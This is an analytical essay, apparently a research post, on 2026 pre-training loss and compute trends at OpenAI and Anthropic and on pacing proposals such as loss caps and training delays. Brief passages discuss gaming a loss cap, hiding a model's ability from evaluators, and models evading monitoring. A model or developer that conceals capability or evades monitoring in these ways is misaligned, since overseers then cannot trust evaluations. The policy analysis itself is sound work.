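The same figures support gw if one tracks only OpenAI's best base model so far and ignores later releases that fell short of it. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the record fell by 0.114, or 0.04 to 0.05 a year. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it fell by another 0.115, or about 0.066 a year, which is faster but less than twice as fast. Most of the sevenfold acceleration comes from counting the years when OpenAI sold models built on an older base as years of slow pre-training progress.

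gw's account and METR's line lead to different expectations for 2027. A backlog runs out, so on gw's account the fall should slow. If loss instead keeps falling at 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI will reach 0.70 around the beginning of February 2027 and 0.68 in March. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between those two values. A model that was still well above 0.70 in the summer would count in gw's favor, unless OpenAI had held back deliberately under a cap on loss of the kind Pachocki proposes.

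The November model is a single data point, which isn't yet enough to establish a slowdown. It is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap of about two months of progress at the new rate, and companies usually have a better model in-house than the one they have just released.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic is a useful comparison because nobody has reported a two-year failure of pre-training there. If better methods were speeding up pre-training everywhere, Anthropic's pre-training loss should also have fallen faster in 2026.

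The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. 机器之心 also gives the loss and index scores in the table below. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September 2026, but Anthropic released the model on November 9.

| Anthropic model | Date | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
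| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | late 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
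| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The values are far lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's models are better. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are worth comparing.

Loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's released models hardly support 机器之心's description of its curve as plunging in 2026. The acceleration appears when unreleased models are included. If the last point is the unreleased November model, the rate since April is 0.043 a year, about twice the earlier rate. But this overstates the recent pace, because it compares a released model with an unreleased one. Anthropic had an in-house model in August with nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, so its unreleased models seem to be about three months ahead of its released ones.

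In an update that Techkoll reports, METR similarly found that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

The total declines in loss fit the explanation that OpenAI was mostly catching up, with perhaps a smaller acceleration that both companies share. Between March 2023 and November 2026, loss fell 16% at OpenAI, from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and 24% at Anthropic, from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough, since each data set has its own unknown floor and Claude 1 started out as the weaker model. Still, even with its steep fall in 2026, OpenAI's loss has not fallen more in total than Anthropic's, which fell at a steadier pace.

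### Why lower loss didn't speed up the capability indices

Finished models did not improve several times faster in 2026, though one might expect them to if base models did. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own capability index.

The earlier break, by contrast, came while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. Epoch AI found that capabilities sped up when reasoning models arrived. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites these two models as an example of how much RL can add. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27 points, over a longer period.

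Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on December 5. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token but not how well it uses a long output, and models differ in both. OpenAI's models improved mainly at using long outputs in 2024 and 2025. If they improved mainly at predicting the next token in 2026, an index that lets models write as much as they like could rise steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which has had less review than its reports.

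The hypothesis fits the OpenAI figures well, and in Anthropic's figures the score also changes independently of loss. All three Sonnet models in the table have a loss of 0.279, yet the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 4.8 points while loss fell by 0.011.

The loss curves are poor evidence that AI as a whole sped up in 2026, but decent evidence that pre-training took over from RL as OpenAI's main source of improvement. Pre-training can improve without growth in training compute, so we need the compute estimates to tell whether that growth has returned.

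### GPT-6 Astra and the old trend

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program, so it is an early test of the idea that only a lack of suitable clusters was holding back larger runs. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at about 9.4e26 FLOP, the highest of any model, according to Our World in Data.

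The estimate for GPT-6's training compute is above 5e26, the top of the range for GPT-4.5. This supports Epoch AI's forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI also produced the estimate, so the check isn't independent. But the forecast was only that OpenAI's training compute would rise again, and it came true without growth returning to five times a year.

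| Starting model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple reached by GPT-6 Astra | Growth a year | What fivefold growth would have given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 | 47 | 3.0 times | 5.3e27 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1e26 to 5e26 | 1.9 to 9.4 | 1.5 to 4.4 times | 1.2e27 to 5.8e27 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 1.9 | 1.7 times | 3.2e27 |

Astra has less than a fifth of the compute it would have had if growth had stayed on trend since GPT-4. Even at fourfold growth a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it would have had about 2.5e27 FLOP. The compute of the largest known run less than doubled in the 14 months after Grok 4, the previous record-holder.

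The estimate for Astra could be well off. If the true figure were three times the estimate, growth since GPT-4 would be about 4.2 times a year, just inside the range for the old trend. If it were a third of the estimate, growth would be 2.2 times a year and Grok 4 would still hold the record. Astra would be exactly on the trend from GPT-4 only if the true figure were almost six times the estimate. An error that large is possible, since Our World in Data's notes allow a factor of ten either way when the inputs are uncertain, but it isn't the most likely case.

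The estimate also doesn't show how the compute was divided. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and "big bets" on pre-training, RL and alignment, but doesn't give the amount of compute used for each. Latent.Space describes the model as "lightly looped", which means that text passes through some of the same layers more than once. Looping increases the computation per token without adding parameters to store, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives too low an estimate unless reused layers are counted each time.

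### Anthropic's runs below 1e26 FLOP

Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心, he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, many of them much less, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same claim to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

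A run of 1e26 FLOP is only five times the size of GPT-4's and about a ninth the size of GPT-6 Astra's. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached 2.9e27 FLOP by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's typical run would therefore have had to be at least 29 times larger to be on trend.

"Most" allows exceptions, and McCandlish didn't name them. The obvious candidates are the largest models, Mythos Preview and the Fable series, since a company that releases several smaller models a year can easily have a majority below the line even if its largest models are above it. The claim also doesn't cover the three unreleased models, which include the one with the lowest loss. It applies only to single training runs, so it excludes experiments and the compute used to generate synthetic data.

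The statement makes some earlier guesses less likely. Ryan Greenblatt's figure of around 1e27 FLOP for Mythos Preview can be right only if that model is one of the exceptions. Large parameter counts remain possible, because only active parameters add to training compute. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes 1e26 FLOP, whether the model has 2 trillion or 10 trillion total parameters.

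Anthropic had a reason to publicize low compute figures for its own models. Laws in California and New York use 1e26 FLOP to define the frontier models they regulate, and since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 1e25. The figures support that argument, but it would be strange for Anthropic to invent them, since they give competitors useful information and draw attention to the fact that current rules could fail to cover some of its best models.

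Anthropic had enough chips to train most of its models with several times the compute, and evidently preferred to use them for something else. A run of 1e26 FLOP would take about 38,000 H100-equivalents running for three months at a third of their peak speed. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic had 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a run of that size would have used about 3% of them.

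The results were still competitive. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, although Anthropic tested its own model with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. Anthropic hasn't said whether Fable 5.2 is one of the models below 1e26 FLOP or an exception. If it is below that level, Anthropic matched OpenAI with about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's training compute or less, which would be the strongest evidence so far for the third position. If it is an exception, this compute comparison doesn't hold.

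### How much of OpenAI's progress came from compute

OpenAI made its runs larger and presumably improved its methods as well. The loss curve plots loss against date, so separating the two effects takes some assumptions. Nobody has estimated GPT-6.2 Astra's compute separately, so this comparison assumes it used about as much as GPT-6 Astra, 47 times GPT-4's. Loss fell by 0.149 from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. How much of that drop would the extra compute have produced with GPT-4's methods?

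One way to estimate the effect of compute is to compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the compute, and its loss was 0.034 lower. At that rate, a 47-fold increase, or about 1.7 tenfold steps, would lower the loss by 0.057. Compute would then explain less than 40% of the fall in loss. Better methods, better data and any faults in the test would explain the rest.

The other approach uses the Chinchilla scaling law. With the original fit, 47 times the compute removes 45% of the reducible loss. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for this test, but it must be below 0.732 because a model has already reached that loss. If the floor were 0.70, the extra compute would lower loss by 0.094, or about 60% of the fall in loss. If it were 0.58, compute alone would explain nearly all of the fall.

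| Basis for the estimate | Fall in loss from 47 times the compute | Share of the actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 | 0.057 | 38% |
| Chinchilla law with a floor of 0.70 | 0.094 | 63% |
| Chinchilla law with a floor of 0.58 | 0.148 | 99% |

The two approaches disagree because GPT-4.5 did worse than the scaling law predicts. With a loss floor of 0.58, training on ten times GPT-4's compute should have lowered its loss to about 0.81, but its actual loss was 0.876. Even with a floor of 0.73, the highest still possible, the loss should have been about 0.856. GPT-4.5 also had the benefit of up to two years of better methods, which should have lowered its loss further.

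One possible reason is that GPT-4.5's run went badly, as SemiAnalysis's account of trouble at OpenAI would suggest. The tokenizer change may also hide part of the gain, or an exponent fitted to ordinary text may be wrong for OpenAI's code. If the run went badly, compute helps more than GPT-4.5 suggested, and OpenAI's success in 2026 owes a lot to larger runs done properly. If the run was normal, OpenAI's progress came mostly from better methods and data. The version of the plot that Raschka requested, with FLOP on the horizontal axis, would distinguish these cases. So would the losses of a few small models trained with GPT-6's methods, since anyone could then compare old and new methods at equal compute.

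### Measuring compute efficiency

Researchers measure an efficiency gain by finding how much compute an older method needs to match a newer one. If it needs 12 times as much, the gain is 12-fold. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year, methods would have improved about 45-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, nearly the same as the 47-fold growth in compute. Effective compute, the product of the two, would have grown about 2,100-fold, with each contributing about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

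The threefold-a-year figure is an average over many models and developers, and it doesn't separate better algorithms from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, which covered details such as the architecture and optimizer, and a public collection of training text from the same year. They trained models using different combinations of old and new recipes and data, with up to 1e19 FLOP per model.

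The researchers couldn't use loss to compare the models, because the models had been trained on different kinds of text. They used OLMES instead, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points. At 1e19 FLOP, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

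If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate of threefold a year would give 729-fold. That estimate could still be right, because Patel and Han tested only public recipes and public data, while the leading companies have methods and data of their own. Easy multiple-choice questions may also miss improvements that matter for harder work, and Patel and Han's largest runs used only a two-millionth of GPT-4's compute.

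The large share from data matters for the debate about routes because a company can train on better text without making the final run larger. Good text is also worth training on more than once, which eases the shortage of text that larger runs face. But filtering that text or generating it with a model can take a lot of compute, which is counted under R&D instead of training. Some of the final run's apparent efficiency may therefore come from compute the developer used beforehand.

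### Whether better methods need larger runs

Small experiments can miss improvements that matter only in large runs. Suppose the reducible loss is aC^(−b) with the old method and a′C^(−b′) with the new one. The efficiency gain at compute C is then

(a/a′)^(1/b) × C^(b′/b − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. For example, the old exponent might be 0.154, the original Chinchilla value, and the new one 0.170. If the two methods perform equally well at 1e19 FLOP, an experiment at that size would find no gain, but the new method would be 5.3 times as efficient at 1e26 FLOP. The difference between these exponents is smaller than the difference between the original and corrected fits to the Chinchilla data, so it would be easy to overlook.

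A developer can't keep making such gains with runs of a fixed size. If many of the best methods of the past few years helped only because runs were growing, efficiency would improve more slowly once growth stopped. The third position, in which efficiency gains replace growth in run size, would then depend on that growth.

Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been so fast that a model's loss now indicates its capability much better than its total training compute does. He expects that, as AI makes research more productive, a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without ever training a model with more than 1e26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, similarly says in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from compute efficiency rather than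 more compute.

Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (2026). METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, while growth in its training compute didn't speed up. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, on which extra research labor barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. He finds it more plausible that compute will limit the speed-up at several times today's pace, but METR's finding doesn't test this milder view. It also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing during that time. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

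Davidson seems right about how little has been tested. Anthropic has shown that a company can compete at the frontier with many runs below 1e26 FLOP, but only for about a year, and with methods it may have learned partly from larger runs, its own or others'. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If so, they may at first make large runs more attractive. An advance that makes every FLOP three times as useful also makes each extra FLOP more useful, and a company with idle chips and a competitor close behind has little reason to leave them unused.

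In any case, Kaplan doesn't expect companies to need fewer chips. He calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP and cost $500 million. At that price per FLOP, a run of 1e26 FLOP would cost about $100 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, so one such run would be about 0.25% of that amount.

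## How voluntary delays and proposed caps change the choice of route

The slowdown after GPT-4 came from costs, chip supply and cheaper ways to improve models, but in late 2026 companies began holding back training for safety reasons. Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote the same day that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. Jakub Pachocki had already proposed that developers agree on limits to pre-training loss. Anthropic's delay and Pachocki's limits apply to pre-training and leave RL largely unrestricted, so they could push compute towards RL even where pre-training is the better investment.

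### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic then moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and the security work is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model's parameters. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

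Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, as Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from RL, pre-training and inference to alignment, security and monitoring. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

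The six-week delay hardly matters for the growth trend. At fivefold growth a year, training compute grows by a factor of 1.2 in that time, much less than the error in any outside estimate of a training run. Research also continues during the delay. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they improve by about 14% over the six weeks, so a run that starts in January should produce a somewhat better model than it would have had it started in November.

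A commenter under StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic's loss curve includes an unreleased November model with a lower loss than any Claude on sale. But there is no evidence that Anthropic timed the delay to fit its schedule, and moving staff out of RL as well as pre-training would be an odd way to prepare for more post-training. Another commenter expected that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause.

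### Pachocki's limits on loss

Pachocki suggests that developers commit to common limits, defined by pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review. The proposal is more urgent because OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

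He names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. The three work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The difficulties are:

- Companies can't easily compare their losses, because each measures on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.
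- Loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger. A value of 0.70 doesn't tell a company whether the model can run a cyberattack or evade monitoring.
- Loss leaves out progress outside pre-training, including everything a model learns from RL.
- Nobody knows the loss floor.

Because the floor is uncertain, it is hard to know how strict a limit is. Suppose the limit were 0.70 on OpenAI's test, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761. With the original Chinchilla exponent, reaching 0.70 would take about 14 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.58, but about 180 times as much if it is 0.65. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, as it did on the old trend, the limit would start to constrain training after about one year with a floor of 0.58 and after nearly two with a floor of 0.65.

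Developers could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite on any text that has one. An auditor would notice that, but milder versions would be harder to spot. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to tokens that make up 0.4% of the test, those tokens would add 0.055 to its loss, more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Auditors could read the training code and data, or train the model briefly to see whether its loss drops. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether a company had cheated or had changed its tokenizer or training objective for good reasons.

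### Why a loss cap favors RL

Kaplan welcomes Pachocki's openness but argues that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. His example is GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on Anthropic's capability index. A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 was more capable. Companies subject to the limit would therefore put more into RL.

Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path" because it could make models less aligned. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. That is a good reason to worry about rapid growth in RL, though it doesn't show that RL is riskier than pre-training for the same gain in ability. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they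 speed up AI research.

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer held at a fixed loss limit would need a third as much pre-training compute after one year and a ninth after two. If pre-training and RL each start with half of the total, RL compute would have to grow almost tenfold in the first year to keep total training compute growing fivefold.

The developer could also use better methods to reach the permitted loss with a smaller, overtrained model. This would keep pre-training runs larger, but it would reduce the compute RL needs, and the developer would run short of text sooner.

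Whether RL could take over from larger pre-training runs depends on how much it needs better base models, and experiments have not yet settled that. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that current base models are already good enough. If so, post-training alone might produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build still smarter systems without breaking the limit.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* is the one attempt to measure how fast models improve when loss stays the same. It studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed base-model loss, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a loss cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The index has been rising about 15 points a year,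 so it would still rise about 8 points a year, more than the 6 that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning.

Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies. A company that could improve only through post-training would work harder on it, which might speed up progress. But progress could also be slower than the figure implies, because developers of open models can train on the output of stronger closed ones. If every leading company stopped at the same loss, none would have a teacher with a better base model.

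### Catching up after a cap ends

Under a cap on loss, researchers can still find better pre-training methods, test them in small runs and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues call these unused advances an overhang. Someone could leak or steal them, and a company could use them all at once if the limit ended or the company broke it. Larsen and colleagues expect AI to catch up very quickly in that case, perhaps to near the path it would have followed without a limit. Their chart of the catch-up assumes a cap on general capabilities, and they expect a slightly smaller overhang from Pachocki's limit because companies would keep using their advances in post-training.

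Suppose the limit lasts a year, during which efficiency improves threefold and the compute available for a pre-training run grows fourfold. The first run afterwards would have 12 times as much effective compute as the last run before the limit. By the original Chinchilla law, that would cut the reducible loss by about 32%, so one run lasting perhaps three months would deliver roughly a year of normal progress. Pre-training would return to its growth trend suddenly, after a period in which almost all growth had come from RL.

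The calculation probably overstates the catch-up because it assumes that research continues at full speed under the limit. Developers couldn't properly test methods that help only in large runs, and less capable models would give researchers less help. Raising the limit gradually would spread out any remaining catch-up.

Larsen and colleagues still support a loss cap. They think an overhang makes the cap harmful only if the damage from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would much prefer to limit research on pre-training methods too, which would leave less to catch up on.

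### Limits on compute or capability instead

A cap on total training compute counts pre-training and RL FLOP equally, so it rules out neither route, but more of one leaves less for the other. The cap might still favor RL somewhat. A chip performs fewer FLOP per hour in RL than in pre-training, which puts RL at a disadvantage when chips are scarce but matters less when the limit is on FLOP and the company has chips to spare.

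The larger problem is that a compute cap would not stop companies from improving their methods. According to McCandlish in 机器之心, a cap at 1e26 FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Companies could also generate synthetic data or train a large teacher model outside the final run, unless the rules counted that compute. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assumed progress would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. For these reasons, Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, though perhaps not the right one.

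AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a cap on measured capability, under which companies would keep their models below a set score on an index such as Epoch AI's. The index would ideally include some private benchmarks to make cheating harder, and outside evaluators could test unreleased models. Companies would have to stop improving a model that reached the limit, whether its gains came from pre-training or RL. They could still make it cheaper, and they would have reason to save up better methods for both stages. A company might also hide a model's ability by not training the model to show it, so this cap depends heavily on the evaluators.

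Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research and development. This cap would slow experiments as well as final training runs, which would limit progress in methods. It would also create an overhang, because a company could move its chips back to research once the cap ended.

| Limit on | Pre-training | RL | What could still improve |
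|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | Stops at the limit, however the gain comes about | Open | Post-training, thinking time, cost |
| Training compute | Competes with RL for the allowance | Competes with pre-training | Methods, data, work outside the final run |
| Measured capability | Open only below the limit | Open only below the limit | Cost, and methods saved for later |
| R&D compute | Slower | Slower | Results per unit of compute |

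Only the first of these clearly favors one route. Adding a capability limit to a loss limit would remove much of RL's advantage, because a company could no longer avoid the restriction by doing more post-training.

### Too much restraint or too little

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay could equal an eighth to a quarter of that lead. One LessWrong commenter uses hypothetical percentages to illustrate the argument against one company stopping alone. If a careful company has an 80% chance of developing AI without disaster and its rivals have a 60% chance, the careful company raises the risk of disaster by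 leaving the race. This argument is much weaker against a limit that all the leading companies share.

However, someone has to check compliance with a shared limit, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's post names no adjudicator. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although other news may have contributed.

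Other critics think these measures are far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the group's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Lifland sees more promise in waiting periods between finishing a model and using it for AI research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress he expects, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.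 Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates of the delays from such a rule are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively, assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these figures are very uncertain. Waiting periods don't favor either route, because they delay AI's help with both pre-training and RL.

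Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the delay. Anthropic hopes to lead the industry and have others copy its safety practices, but he thinks its standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that its pursuit of the lead makes others race too. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.
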